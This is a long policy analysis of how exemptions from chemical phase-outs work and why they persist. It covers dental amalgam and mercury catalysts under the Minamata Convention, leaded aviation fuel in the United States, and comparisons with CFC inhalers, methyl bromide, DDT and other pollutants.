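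Campaigners against mercury argued mainly about the date. Florian Schulze, of the European Network for Environmental Medicine, told Global Health NOW that many countries had already shown the alternatives to be "effective, efficient and affordable". That is a reasonable argument against delay, though what is affordable in a wealthy country may not be elsewhere. In its *ZMWG summary and considerations on the outcome of COP 6* (2025), the Zero Mercury Working Group, a campaign coalition, called the decision a historic milestone and did not criticise the exception.

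### What the exception leaves to the dentist

The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/3* (2025) makes an exception when a dentist considers amalgam necessary "based on the needs of the patient". It does not define necessity or limit the number of fillings. It also does not require the dentist to try another material first, or anyone to check the dentist's judgement. The Parties must review the need for the exception at their twelfth conference, which should be in about 2037 if they keep meeting every two years. The exception will stay in place if they fail to agree.

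There is a good case for leaving the decision to the dentist. Whether a tooth needs amalgam depends on how deep the cavity is, whether the dentist can keep it dry and how long the patient can cooperate. A committee could not judge these things from a distance, and a patient in pain cannot wait for it to issue a permit.

The wording can cover very different situations. A dentist might use amalgam because composite would fail in a particular tooth, because the patient cannot afford composite, or because the dentist was never properly trained to place it. Half of the British clinicians in the survey had little or no confidence in using composite below the gum line. If they considered amalgam necessary there, they would often be right given what they could safely do themselves, but another dentist might have managed without it.

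Dentists may also have a financial reason to prefer amalgam. The English NHS pays the same fee for either material, so a dentist who chooses composite does more work for the same money. The test also considers only the patient's needs, although most of the environmental harm falls on others. Under it, even a conscientious dentist has no reason to weigh the mercury that a crematorium will release decades later.

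The exception is also hard to apply under a treaty that controls manufacture and trade. Manufacturers have to make amalgam before dentists examine the patients, so they can't know which fillings will be necessary. Makers of CFC inhalers had to justify a specific tonnage in advance, but the amalgam decision gives no way to estimate a legitimate supply. Dentists will have plenty of amalgam for other uses if governments allow enough for every possible need. If demand becomes very small, manufacturers may stop production, and the exception will be of little use to the patients who need it.

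Countries that ended amalgam early, such as Norway and Sweden, offer some indirect evidence of how much use might remain. Bailey describes a large Norwegian study from when dentists there could still choose amalgam. They preferred it for deep cavities, certain teeth and patients prone to decay. Even so, amalgam fillings failed less often than composites, though both rarely failed. This suggests that demand for exceptions would come mostly from difficult cases.

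It is harder to estimate how many such cases there would be elsewhere. According to Bailey and colleagues, dentists in many affluent European countries used very little amalgam even before the EU ban, and patients paid the extra cost of composite. This shows that a health system can manage with little amalgam when someone pays for the alternative, but it is weaker evidence about England, where amalgam still predominates in NHS fillings for back teeth. A survey in Slovenia found that insurance coverage strongly influences which material dentists use. I therefore expect the same exception to be rare in one country and routine in another, depending largely on who pays.

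The Parties may have few figures for the 2037 review. Once the new end date applies to a Party with no other exemption, that Party no longer has to report on its phase-down measures. The treaty's secretariat is drafting a new reporting form. Unless the form includes a question about how often dentists use the exception, the Parties will have to judge the need for it without that information.

### Five more years for lamps and switches

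The Convention also has a separate exemption with a firm time limit. A country can register to keep making or trading a product for up to five years after its phase-out date, and the Parties can extend the exemption once, for up to five more years. According to the Minamata Convention's *Extension of exemptions pursuant to article 6 of the Convention* (2025), a country that asks for an extension must explain why it needs more time and what it is doing to end that need. The Parties must also consider the available alternatives.

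Thirteen countries registered exemptions for products such as batteries, lamps and measuring devices, most of which had a phase-out date of 2020. None withdrew its exemption early. When the exemptions were about to expire in 2025, only Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked for extensions. The time limit therefore seems to have worked in most cases, although a lapsed exemption does not prove that the product has disappeared.

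The three countries gave mostly practical reasons. Bangladesh cited a lack of recent market data and of affordable alternatives for some products. Thailand needed to build its capacity to replace the products, and India wanted more time to reach rural and remote areas. The African countries thought the requests did not meet the treaty's criteria and, with Switzerland and Uruguay, proposed referring the three countries to the compliance committee instead. IPEN, a network of campaign groups, objected that countries had already had more than enough time and that some had received money to help with the switch.

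The Parties granted all three requests. The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025) records that two countries had submitted revised requests with more of the required information, which implies that the third received its extension without doing so. This was the first time the Parties had considered such requests, and they were evidently lenient. But firm rules limited that leniency, since the Parties could not grant more than five years and the countries cannot ask again for the same products.

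Countries could use the same procedure for amalgam. A country that registered an exemption from the 2034 date and later obtained an extension could keep making or importing amalgam until 2044, whether or not a dentist considered it necessary. The dentist's exception could continue after 2044.

### A deadline that depends on a finding

The Parties handled mercury in plastics manufacturing differently. Vinyl chloride monomer is the main ingredient of PVC, and making it is the largest remaining industrial process that uses mercury. Most of the world makes it from ethylene, without mercury. China mainly makes it from acetylene, with a mercury compound as the catalyst. About 70 plants in China and one in India still use the mercury process.

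The Convention requires countries to end this use five years after the Parties establish that mercury-free catalysts "based on existing processes" are technically and economically feasible. It sets no fixed date. In theory this is sensible, because it doesn't force factories to close before a substitute exists and gives them time to convert once one does. But it also gives people a reason to fight over the finding, because the five-year period can't start without it.

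In Geneva, the EU, Norway and the United States proposed that the Parties make the finding. Switzerland had reported that full-scale plants were already using gold and copper catalysts competitively, and the United States pointed to commercial use in China itself. China replied that its own trials had left doubts about performance, cost and environmental safety. The UN agency running a demonstration project in China also reported some difficulties. The Minamata Convention's *Consideration of the feasibility of mercury-free alternatives for manufacturing vinyl chloride monomer* (2025) summarises these submissions but does not resolve the disagreement.

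Part of the disagreement is about the wording. PVC can be made from ethylene without mercury, but that is a different process, and an acetylene plant cannot adopt it by changing the catalyst. China could therefore argue that the evidence from other countries did not settle the question. Evidence from commercial plants using new catalysts is more directly relevant, and it makes it hard to argue that the switch is technically infeasible. It is less clear whether the catalysts are economical across 70 plants.

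China wanted a report on how to measure feasibility before anyone made a finding. Opponents said the treaty did not require such a report and that it would set a dangerous precedent. The Parties have never agreed on whether they may vote on matters of substance, so China's objection blocked the finding. The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/5* (2025) notes the lack of consensus and postpones the question to the next conference, in June 2027.

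China had some reason to ask for criteria, because the Parties had tied a deadline to feasibility without saying how to measure it or who would decide if they disagreed. But the country with the most to lose from a finding of feasibility could also block it, and delay did it no harm. An independent panel with published criteria, or a fixed date that applied unless the Parties agreed to postpone it, would have made delay harder.

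If the Parties make the finding in 2027, vinyl chloride producers will have to stop using mercury in 2032. Countries must also stop mining new mercury by that year, so the remaining plants may run short of mercury even if the Parties never agree that the plants can do without it.

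## Leaded aviation fuel, one supply for every aircraft

Small piston-engine aircraft in the United States still burn leaded petrol, three decades after cars there stopped using it. Congress left aircraft out when it banned lead in fuel for road vehicles, so this use never needed an exemption, and pilots have never had to show that they need leaded fuel. According to the National Academies' *Options for Reducing Lead Emissions from Piston-Engine Aircraft* (2021), between a third and two-fifths of the aircraft need leaded fuel with their current engines. The others could fly on an unleaded fuel already on the market, but most airports stock only one grade of aviation petrol, and it contains lead.

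That grade is 100LL, short for "100-octane low lead". About 175,000 active aircraft burned some 180 million gallons of it in 2023, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Avgas* (2026). Some of these aircraft fight fires, carry patients or supply remote villages. But the National Academies report that pilot training and personal flying each make up about 40% of the hours flown. Much of the personal flying would probably fail an essential-use test.

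### Why some engines need lead

In a piston engine, a spark lights a compressed mixture of fuel and air, and the burning gas pushes a piston. The power of a typical aircraft engine is

P = p × V × N / 120

where p is the average pressure on the pistons, V is the total volume of the cylinders and N is the number of revolutions per minute. The 120 is there because a minute has 60 seconds and each cylinder fires only on every second revolution. Weight matters a great deal in an aircraft, so designers want more power without a larger engine. They get it by raising the pressure, either by compressing the mixture more before the spark or by forcing in extra air with a turbocharger.

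At high pressure and temperature, however, the mixture can explode instead of burning smoothly. This explosion, called knock, can wreck an engine in flight. A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knock. Since the 1920s refiners have raised the number by adding tetraethyl lead. Without the additive, 100LL would have an octane number of about 94, which is enough for low-powered engines but not for many high-powered ones. Lead also protects the valves from wear, although it fouls the spark plugs.

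The FAA certifies an aircraft or engine type with the fuel its manufacturer specified, and the pilot may not use another without further approval. Many aircraft certified since the early 1970s are approved only for 100LL because no other grade was on sale at the time. Their engines could probably run on 94 octane, so counting certificates overstates how many aircraft need lead.

New aircraft will not solve the problem soon. The average single-engine aeroplane is nearly 50 years old, and manufacturers delivered only about 900 new piston aeroplanes in the United States in 2019. A new one cost more than $550,000 on average, compared with about $60,000 for a typical single-engine aircraft already in the fleet.

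### How the law left aircraft out

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act banned leaded fuel for motor vehicles from 1996. The Act defines a motor vehicle as one designed for streets and highways, and it covers aircraft in separate provisions. Those provisions require the EPA to set emission standards for engines, and the FAA to set standards for fuel, only after the EPA finds that an aircraft pollutant endangers public health or welfare.

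The EPA made that finding for lead in October 2023, nearly 28 years after the road ban took effect. In July 2026 the FAA had still not started writing its rule because it was waiting for more information. Treating aircraft separately made sense because an engine failure is far more dangerous in the air than on a road. But leaving them out of the ban entirely meant that no authority had to decide which aircraft needed lead, or how much.

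A fuel called 100VLL, for "very low lead", has a maximum lead content about 20% below that of 100LL. Since 2011 the FAA has accepted it for every aircraft that uses 100LL, and it needs no new tanks or changes to aircraft. Yet no refiner sells it. The National Academies suggest that refiners have no strong reason to pay for the costlier ingredients and tighter quality control. Aircraft therefore still use 100LL even though a substitute with less lead does the same job.

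Ordinary car petrol, another substitute, largely disappeared as an option because of other environmental policies. In the 1980s, tens of thousands of aircraft owners obtained approval to use it, and it was cheaper. Refiners later changed its composition to meet clean-air rules, and nearly all of it came to contain ethanol because of a national renewable-fuel requirement. Ethanol attracts water and can corrode an aircraft's fuel system, so the approvals do not allow it. Some airports still sell ethanol-free car petrol, but pilots can no longer rely on finding suitable fuel at a filling station.

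### One tank for everyone

Until the 1960s, airports could buy several grades of aviation petrol. Airlines and air forces then switched to jets, which burn a different fuel, and the remaining market became too small to support separate grades. By 1972 suppliers had settled on 100LL without any order from a regulator. It was the only grade that suited all the remaining users, because an engine that needs less octane can safely use more.

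Airports buy a single fuel that suits the most demanding engines, and the other aircraft burn it too. The number of aircraft that need leaded fuel is therefore a poor guide to how much lead the fleet uses.

Estimates differ on how many piston aircraft could do without leaded fuel. An FAA review of certificates in 2011 found that 57% could use 94-octane fuel. Swift Fuels, which sells an unleaded 94-octane petrol called UL94, puts the figure at 68%, and more recently at over 70%. These aircraft tend to be smaller and fly less. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) estimated in 2010 that aircraft needing 100 octane burned as much as 70% of the fuel, while FLYING's *What's Being Done About the Growing Movement Toward Unleaded Avgas?* gives 60 to 70%. This share is often quoted, but nobody seems to have measured it directly, so it remains uncertain.

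Suppose a small airport has 20 aircraft, of which 13 can use UL94 and seven need 100 octane. At the national average of about 1,000 gallons per aircraft, they burn 20,000 gallons a year, and the seven that need 100 octane burn 14,000 of those. If the airport has one tank, all 20,000 gallons contain lead, about 36 kilograms of it at the average concentration. With a second tank for UL94, 6,000 gallons would be unleaded. That would cut lead use by 11 kilograms, which is less than a third, even though nearly two-thirds of the aircraft would have switched.

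A 5,000-gallon tank costs about $110,000 to install. Spread over 20 years, without interest, that comes to 92 cents per gallon of unleaded UL94 if all eligible owners buy it, and twice that if only half do. The fuel itself also tends to cost more than leaded 100LL. In July 2024, it averaged 68 cents a gallon more at airports selling both, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). The difference ranged from $1.50 less at Santa Monica to $2.82 more at Sebring in Florida, and some airports subsidised their prices. An owner who can legally use either fuel has little financial reason to choose UL94, apart from lower maintenance costs.

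The same calculation applies nationally. The EPA estimated lead emissions from aviation petrol at 468 tons a year, and the reductions below are relative to that figure.

| Change | Lead avoided each year (tons) | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Every eligible aircraft uses UL94, if all aircraft burn equal amounts | 267–318 | 57–68% |
| Every eligible aircraft uses UL94, if they burn 30% of the fuel | 140 | 30% |
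| 100VLL replaces 100LL everywhere | 92 | 20% |
| Eligible aircraft use UL94 and the rest use 100VLL | 205 | 44% |

The last row combines the National Academies' assumptions. All of these figures are probably too high, because the EPA assumed that 100LL always contains the maximum permitted lead, whereas samples averaged 16% less. The benefit of 100VLL is especially doubtful. The average batch of 100LL is already close to the maximum lead allowed in 100VLL, so refiners could comply by changing only the batches above it.

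Even so, a combination of existing fuels could have removed a good part of the lead years ago. In summer 2026, about 3,200 American airports sold 100LL and 212 sold unleaded petrol. Most of the 212 probably sell car petrol, since 172 airports offered it in early 2025 and only 36 offered UL94.

### Lead near airports

Piston aircraft are the largest source of lead emissions in the United States, accounting for about 70% of the lead that entered the air in 2017, according to the EPA. Their share is this large partly because cars and factories emit far less lead than they once did. But even small amounts of lead harm children's developing brains. AIN (2021) quoted Amy Pritchett, the aerospace engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, as saying there was "no known safe level of lead in the blood".

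The best-known study of people near an airport was done around Reid-Hillview, a busy training airport in San Jose, California. Santa Clara County, which owns the airport, commissioned the economist Sammy Zahran and colleagues to examine about 17,000 blood tests taken between 2011 and 2020 from children living within 1.5 miles. They compared the children by distance from the airport, wind direction and the amount of piston-aircraft traffic before each test, and adjusted for other sources of lead, such as old housing.

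Children who lived closer to the airport or downwind of it had higher blood lead levels, and these levels rose with air traffic. Children downwind had about 0.4 micrograms per decilitre more than children upwind. That is modest compared with the 3.5 micrograms per decilitre at which American health authorities recommend follow-up for a young child, but it affects a whole neighbourhood. The study was observational, so some unmeasured difference between households could explain part of the result. It is harder to think of one that would also vary with wind direction and air traffic, so the airport is a convincing source.

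It is less clear how far these results apply elsewhere, because Reid-Hillview has more traffic and closer neighbours than most airfields. Air measurements can also mislead. *Alternative Unleaded Fuels for General Aviation Piston Airplanes* (Anderson et al.) notes that lead monitors at two airports stood near the areas where pilots test their engines before take-off, which are likely to have the highest concentrations. The study of children's blood avoids that problem.

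In 2023 the EPA found that lead from these aircraft contributes to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger health. It did not need to show how much harm each airport causes. The finding obliged both agencies to regulate, but did not itself ban leaded fuel.

### Three fuels that could replace 100LL

UL94 cannot serve the whole fleet, so three companies or partnerships have developed unleaded fuels of about 100 octane. These fuels are reaching the market by two routes. Under the older route, the developer proves that its fuel works in particular aircraft and engine models and obtains a supplemental type certificate. Owners of those models then buy permission from the developer to use the fuel. Under the newer route, fleet authorisation, the FAA leads the testing and approves a fuel for many models at once, and owners do not have to buy a certificate. Fleet authorisation also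 covers pumps, hoses and storage tanks, which the older route does not.

Fleet authorisation requires a production standard from ASTM International, a body where fuel companies, manufacturers and other experts agree on specifications. The older route lets a developer use its own specification instead.

| | G100UL | 100R | UL100 (also UL100E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) | Swift Fuels | LyondellBasell and VP Racing |
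| FAA approval by July 2026 | Nearly all piston aeroplanes, with helicopters still to come | More than 1,600 aircraft models | None yet |
| Fleet authorisation | Not sought | Expected in 2027 | Expected in 2027 |
| ASTM standard | None, but GAMI is now seeking one | Production standard since 2025 | Test standard since 2025 |
| Availability | Four airports | Limited sales, including to flight schools | Testing only |

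On paper, G100UL has been a nearly complete substitute since 2022, and GAMI has produced more than a million gallons. But mechanics and manufacturers have reported problems. A California mechanic found that it damaged paint in some conditions and made nitrile sealing rings swell beyond their certified limits after five or six days of soaking. GAMI recommends replacing nitrile parts with parts made of other materials. In 2024 the aircraft maker Cirrus reported that the fuel degraded the sealant in its tanks. The FAA says surface preparation may also have contributed, and the cause remains unsettled. In 2025 the agency asked users to report good and bad experiences.

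Although these reports do not show that G100UL is unsafe in most aircraft, they show why a certificate is not enough to persuade an airport to sell a fuel. Airports and fuel distributors worry about who will pay if a fuel damages an aircraft or a tank, and many prefer one with an ASTM standard because other companies have reviewed its composition and test results.

Swift's 100R has the production standard but covers less of the fleet. According to AOPA, Swift says the approved models account for about 55% of current 100LL use. 100R contains an additive meant to protect valve seats, the surfaces the valves close against. In 2023, the University of North Dakota, which runs a large flight school, reported problems with valve-seat wear in engines using UL94. The engine maker Lycoming concluded that UL94 may contribute to the wear under certain conditions, but it could not identify a single cause.

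Mixing the new fuels could be a harder problem than any of these. Each of the three can be mixed with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, or its developer is seeking approval on that basis. In early 2025 GAMI said its fuel could also mix with Swift's, while Swift advised against it. By July 2026, according to the FAA, none of the developers supported mixing its fuel with a rival's. A pilot who left home with one unleaded fuel might land at an airport that sold only another. Pilots do not have this problem while 100LL is the common supply, so having several good substitutes could make the transition harder than having one.

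### Why the FAA ruled out a drop-in replacement

The FAA has concluded that a "drop-in" fuel, which pilots had long hoped to use without paperwork or modifications, is not feasible.

Leaded fuel persists partly because of how 100LL is defined. The ASTM standard for 100LL requires at least 0.28 grams of lead per litre, so an unleaded fuel cannot meet it however well it performs. A specification kept fluorine-free foams out of American airports in a similar way. Synthetic jet fuel avoids this problem because the finished blend meets the same standard as ordinary jet fuel.

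Leaded fuel also persists for a technical reason. An industry research council evaluated 279 experimental fuels and tested nearly 80 blends in engines. The FAA's programme, which began in 2014, found no unleaded fuel that both complied with the 100LL standard and worked in every engine, so removing the lead requirement from the standard would not be enough.

A fuel can be a good substitute without being a drop-in replacement. Every aircraft will need at least a new label by the fuel cap, a supplement to its manual and an entry in its logbook. For most certified aircraft, a mechanic or repair station has to make the changes. Some aircraft may need different ignition timing, new pistons or a system that injects fluid to prevent knock, and a few may need a new engine. Nobody yet knows how many aircraft fall into each group, and the cost depends on those numbers.

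### A law that protects the supply of leaded fuel

Santa Clara County stopped selling leaded fuel at its two airports, Reid-Hillview and San Martin, at the start of 2022, without waiting for the FAA. The FAA then investigated whether the county had broken the conditions of its federal airport grants. Residents wanted the lead exposure to end, while pilots objected that aircraft needing 100-octane fuel could no longer refuel there. Pilots' groups also feared that someone might put 94-octane fuel in one of those aircraft.

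Congress largely sided with the pilots in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. An airport that receives federal grants may not restrict sales of 100LL if the fuel was available there at any time in 2022. This rule applies until the end of 2030, or until the airport or a fuel seller there offers a qualifying unleaded replacement. The FAA must have authorised the replacement for "nearly all" piston aircraft and engine models, and the fuel must meet an industry standard or another standard that the FAA accepts. An airport that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $5,000 a day. Santa Clara's airports appear to fall outside the rule because their sales ended before 2022.

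The law goes further for Alaska, where neither the FAA nor the EPA may restrict 100LL until the end of 2032, unless a suitable replacement becomes widely available sooner.

The 2024 Act protects leaded fuel more strongly than any of the exemptions protect CFCs, methyl bromide, DDT or amalgam. Those exemptions allow a hazardous use to continue, whereas the Act requires airports to keep supplying the hazard. The safety argument for this rule is sound, since an aircraft cannot stop by the roadside when the right fuel is unavailable. Scattered local bans could strand pilots or tempt them to use the wrong fuel. But the rule also protects sales to people who could use UL94, and it prevents a small airport with one tank from switching to UL94 even if nearly all of its customers could use it. A narrower law could have let such airports switch when pilots could easily get 100LL nearby.

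California will ban sales of leaded aviation fuel from 1 January 2031, the day after the federal duty expires. Colorado gives aircraft owners tax credits towards the cost of approval to use unleaded fuel and offers grants to airports. The National Academies report that bills for earlier bans failed in New Mexico and Washington.

The European Union put the burden of proof on suppliers and users instead. It made tetraethyl lead subject to authorisation under REACH, with a cut-off date of 1 May 2025. A company that wants to continue has to apply and make a case about risks, benefits and alternatives, although one that applied in time may carry on while the Commission decides. American users have never had to make that case, even though their fuel and engines are much the same.

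### The FAA's plan for 2030 and 2032

The FAA published its transition plan on 30 July 2026. It keeps the goals that government and industry had already set, which are to end the use of leaded fuel by the end of 2030, and by the end of 2032 in Alaska. The work has four phases:

- **Until spring 2027,** the FAA will finish its approvals and compare the three fuels under identical conditions, including what happens when they are mixed.
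- **Until mid-to-late 2028,** airports and pilots will gain experience with the new fuels while 100LL stays on sale, and the FAA will begin writing its rule.
- **By the end of 2030,** airports outside Alaska will switch.
- **By the end of 2032,** Alaska will switch.

Alaska has a strong case for more time to phase out leaded fuel. More than 80% of its communities aren't connected to a state or long-distance highway, and for most, small aircraft are the only year-round transport. Bulk fuel typically arrives once a year, and many remote places have only one tank, which they can't safely empty before refilling it with a different fuel. The extra lead would be limited, because Alaska uses about 8.5 million gallons a year, less than 5% of the national total.

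The 2030 deadline for the rest of the country looks doubtful. The 2024 Act requires the FAA to "facilitate" the end of leaded fuel by then but does not ban it, and the FAA says that federal regulations will be necessary. Producers may need more than two years to start making a new fuel at scale, and many are waiting to see which one the industry accepts. If that becomes clear only in late 2028, they will have almost no time to spare. The distribution system also holds 9 to 18 months' supply of 100LL, so refiners would have to stop making it between mid-2029 and early 2030 for airports to run out by the deadline.

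Chris Rocheleau, then the FAA's deputy administrator, called the 2030 date "aggressive" and said the agency would not enforce an arbitrary date at the expense of safety, according to AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*. The caution is reasonable, but the FAA recognises that delay can lead to more delay. Without a mandate, owners have little reason to modify an aircraft for a fuel they may not be able to find, and airports have little reason to stock a fuel that few aircraft can use.

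The FAA expects the market to choose the replacement. Katie Pribyl, acting co-president of AOPA, thinks this is probably unrealistic and wants the FAA to help the industry decide, since the agency is doing the tests. She seems to be right, at least if the fuels can't be mixed. Airports with a single tank need to know which fuel their neighbours and visiting pilots will choose, and a market of competing sellers does not easily provide that information. The fuel developers have each invested in a different formula and have little reason to accept a competitor's.

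Pilots are also worried about the cost. AOPA warns that expensive modifications to thousands of old aircraft would slow the transition. AVweb's *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* points out that the FAA has made no general provision for owners whose aircraft would cost too much to modify, and no permanent exception for 100LL. One commenter on the report wanted two tanks, so that most owners would not pay for octane they do not need. Another replied that most of the fuel goes into aircraft that do need it. Both are right, and they are arguing over who should pay for the second tank. People living near airports also have a stake in the answer, because UL94 could reduce their exposure to lead before anyone settles on a fuel for the whole fleet.

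The supply of leaded fuel may end before an unleaded replacement is ready. One company makes all the tetraethyl lead for the American market, and it has indicated that it will eventually stop. The FAA is reluctant to rely on other possible sources, such as China. If the supply did end early, the aircraft that most need 100 octane would be grounded or have to fly with restrictions, while many others could continue on UL94 at airports that stocked it.

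## What decides how large an exemption is and how long it lasts

The five cases only partly support the idea that exemptions persist because substitutes are lacking. In nearly all of them, users had difficulty replacing the old product. But several exemptions lasted for years after a workable substitute arrived, and the exemption for American epinephrine inhalers ended when no CFC-free version was on sale. Approval rules, prices, expiry dates and the supply of the old product explain much of the difference.

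### The five cases side by side

Methyl bromide has two columns here because the Montreal Protocol treats its two groups of users so differently.

| | CFC inhalers | Methyl bromide, critical uses | Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | DDT against malaria | Dental amalgam | Leaded aviation fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Annual quantity | Annual quantity | Exclusion from controls | Acceptable purpose | Professional's judgement | Omission from the ban |
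| Who decides | The Parties, on expert advice | The Parties, on expert advice | Each government | Each government | Each dentist | Congress, by leaving aircraft out |
| Cap | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Expiry date | Every year | Every year | None | None | None, but a review in about 2037 | None, only a goal of 2030 (2032 in Alaska) |
| Years since general phase-out | 30 | 21 | 21 | 22 | Phase-out due in 2034 | 30 |
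| Share of former use remaining | 0% | 0.02% in 2025 | About 80% in 2024 | 6% in 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| State of substitutes | Available for every treatment | Workable for nearly all crops | Could replace 30–40% | Effective but dearer than DDT | Adequate for most fillings | Suitable for over half of aircraft, with more fuels arriving |
| Outcome | Ended in about 2016 | No requests in 2026 | Continues | Three countries in 2023 | Not yet tested | Continues |

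Each percentage compares the latest figure for an exempted use with an earlier one. The earlier figures are 10,000 tonnes at the peak for inhalers, 16,050 tonnes authorised for critical uses in 2005, about 10,000 tonnes a year for quarantine and pre-shipment, and 6,170 tonnes of DDT in 2008. The years are counted from the deadline for industrialised countries to 2026, except for DDT, where they start when the Stockholm Convention entered into force.

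Annual caps may not be decisive. Both uses with a cap have ended or nearly ended, but they also had some of the better substitutes, and DDT use fell by 94% without a cap.

### Four meanings of "no substitute"

People who say that a use has no substitute may mean that none exists, that no regulator has approved one, that users cannot afford one, or that none works for the most demanding users. It matters which they mean, because chemists and engineers have to invent a missing product, whereas a regulator can approve an existing one and a government can help users pay for it.

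| | None exists | None approved | None affordable | None suits the hardest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC inhalers | Until companies reformulated each drug | While the FDA waited for evidence | For some patients | Little sign of this |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Rarely | In parts of California and on Prince Edward Island | Often, by the expert committee's test | Where new plant diseases appeared |
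| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | Perhaps for some pests | Where importing countries insist on the gas | Sometimes | Where no pest may survive |
| DDT | No | Where new products await registration | In southern Africa | Cheap pyrethroids fail against resistant mosquitoes |
| Amalgam | No | No | In some health systems | Deep cavities and patients who cannot keep still |
| Leaded fuel | No drop-in fuel | For some aircraft | Where an airport needs a second tank | High-powered engines |

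A complete lack of substitutes was the rarest problem. More often, substitutes existed but authorities had not approved them, which was part of the reason for the exemption. Canada's last methyl bromide exemption, for example, existed because a province would not allow the available substitutes.

The burdens described as "unaffordable" vary widely. Switching from DDT to the newest insecticides adds about $1.07 to $1.50 per person protected per year, while the EPA expected Californian strawberry growers to lose most of their income per acre. Health programmes may still find it harder to cope, because they cannot raise their prices.

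The most demanding users can also determine how much of the old product everyone else uses. At an airport with a single fuel tank, for example, every aircraft that refuels gets the fuel the most demanding ones need. The amalgam exception is better designed in this respect because a dentist can use amalgam for one difficult tooth and composite for the next, though dentists may not be that selective.

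If missing substitutes determined how long exemptions last, use would fall soon after a good substitute arrived and continue where there was none. The inhaler exemption fits this pattern over 20 years, but the 12-year wait for albuterol does not. DDT fits poorly because much of the decline in its use came from insects becoming resistant to it. The American and Canadian strawberry nurseries also fit poorly, since their legal categories differed more than their substitutes did.

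### Organised users and producers

Lobbying partly explains how large exemptions are and how long they last. Strawberry growers supplied much of the cost data behind their exemption, dental associations campaigned for the later amalgam date, and Congress protected sales of leaded fuel after pilots objected to local bans.

Governments are sometimes open about such interests. The Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* lists the reasons they gave for registering exemptions. Mexico registered to make 6,800 tonnes a year of pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative for utility poles, almost all of it for export to the United States. It gave the existence of the factory as its reason. The exemption still expired after five years, in December 2021, so the producer's interest may have secured the exemption but did not keep it in place.

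Producers can also help end exemptions. GlaxoSmithKline asked the FDA to remove three inhaled drugs from the essential-use list, and India's DDT maker moved into bed nets. Companies seem to defend an old product mainly when they have nothing to replace it with. Lobbying therefore explains the protection of amalgam and leaded fuel better than it explains the end of CFC inhalers, where some of the most influential companies stood to gain from the switch.

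### Loose criteria and missing expiry dates

Loose criteria affect the size of an exemption more than how long it lasts. A use of methyl bromide only had to matter to a market to count as critical, so growers could claim an exemption for what had been the chemical's main use. The United States began with an exemption equal to 37% of its 1991 baseline. Inhalers, by contrast, had never used more than about 1% of the world's CFCs, so even a generous exemption for them would have been small. Despite its initial size, the methyl bromide exemption shrank to almost nothing under repeated review.

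The Stockholm register allows a broader test of expiry dates because it records many exemptions with the default five-year limit. One group covered HBCD, a flame retardant in polystyrene insulation for buildings. Brazil and Türkiye wrote that they had no appropriate alternatives and that the transition would take time. Their exemptions expired in November 2019, along with those of Czechia and Saudi Arabia. The European Union, which had registered 13,000 tonnes a year, had already stopped in 2017. Nigeria registered an exemption for lindane, an insecticide, to treat head lice and scabies, stating that there was "no alternative". It withdrew the exemption in October 2012, about two years after the ban took effect, and named alternative medicines in its withdrawal notice.

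These entries suggest that a lack of alternatives is often temporary, and that a default expiry date makes governments check whether one has become available. But the page lists only exemptions that ended, so we can't tell from it how often the default has this effect. It also records legal permission rather than actual use. Weber (2024) warns in *Production, use and trade of POPs newly listed in the Stockholm Convention* that governments and companies often don't know that a product contains a listed chemical, so use may continue without registration.

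The Parties can also postpone an expiry date. Exemptions for firefighting foam containing PFOA, one of the PFAS, expired in 2025 for the EU, Norway, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Viet Nam. South Korea asked for more time, and the Parties gave it until June 2030, as IISD reports. South Korea had decided to replace its foams but had not finished. IPEN opposed the extension in *Quick Views for the Conferences of the Parties to the Stockholm, Basel* (2025), arguing that fluorine-free foams work as well. If IPEN is right, the delay came from changing equipment and disposing of old foam, which a better foam would not have sped up much.

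Some deadlines fail. Countries were supposed to stop using equipment containing PCBs, toxic oils found in old transformers, by 2025. IPEN says about 30% of countries are on track and blames the delays on poor inventories and a lack of money. An expiry date seems to work best when users must buy more each year, as with a fumigant or an asthma drug. It has less effect on equipment already in place.

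### When producers stop

The loss of a supplier can end a use that the law still allows. PFOS, another of the PFAS, is the clearest example. By 2020 the Stockholm Convention allowed only one use of it without an end date, in bait for leaf-cutting ants, which strip crops. Brazil had registered for this use and imported about 31 tonnes a year of the starting chemical from China. China stopped production in 2021, and Weber knows of no other producer. Brazil's imports fell to 9.2 tonnes in 2022 and to zero in 2023. Weber expects the use to end when the remaining stocks run out.

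In 2019 the Parties removed most of the other permitted uses, which probably made it less worthwhile to keep a factory open. The ants remained a problem, however, and in 2025 the Parties allowed another banned chemical, chlorpyrifos, to be used against them.

Shrinking supply also made the last CFC inhalers harder to sustain, and it now threatens the remaining uses of methyl bromide and DDT. Leaded fuel is different because the exempted product is still the main one on the market. The unleaded substitute has the small supply chain, and sellers struggle to cover the cost of separate tanks for it. A shrinking supply can therefore end an exemption only once most users have stopped using the product. It is also a poor way to set the end date, since the last factory may close before the people who most need the product have a replacement.

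### What the Parties exempted in 2025

In 2025, the Stockholm Convention's Parties listed chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that can harm children's developing brains, for elimination. The treaty's expert committee had recommended exemptions for seven uses. The Parties approved 22 without sending the additional ones back for expert review, according to the Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025). The exemptions listed in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) cover particular pests on 18 crops, including barley and wheat, as well as leaf-cutting ants, locusts, cattle ticks, and insects that attack wood in building foundations.

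India's pesticide manufacturers led much of the opposition to an outright ban, with their government's support. AgriBusiness Global's *India* sets out their case, which uses "no substitute" in several ways:

- For cutworms on chickpeas, grubs on onions and termites on wheat, India had no **registered** alternative.
- For many crops, the alternatives **cost more**, at $7 to $72 per hectare for each spraying, compared with $2.40 to $12 for chlorpyrifos.
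- On cabbages and aubergines, farmers needed chlorpyrifos to slow the spread of **resistance** to other insecticides.
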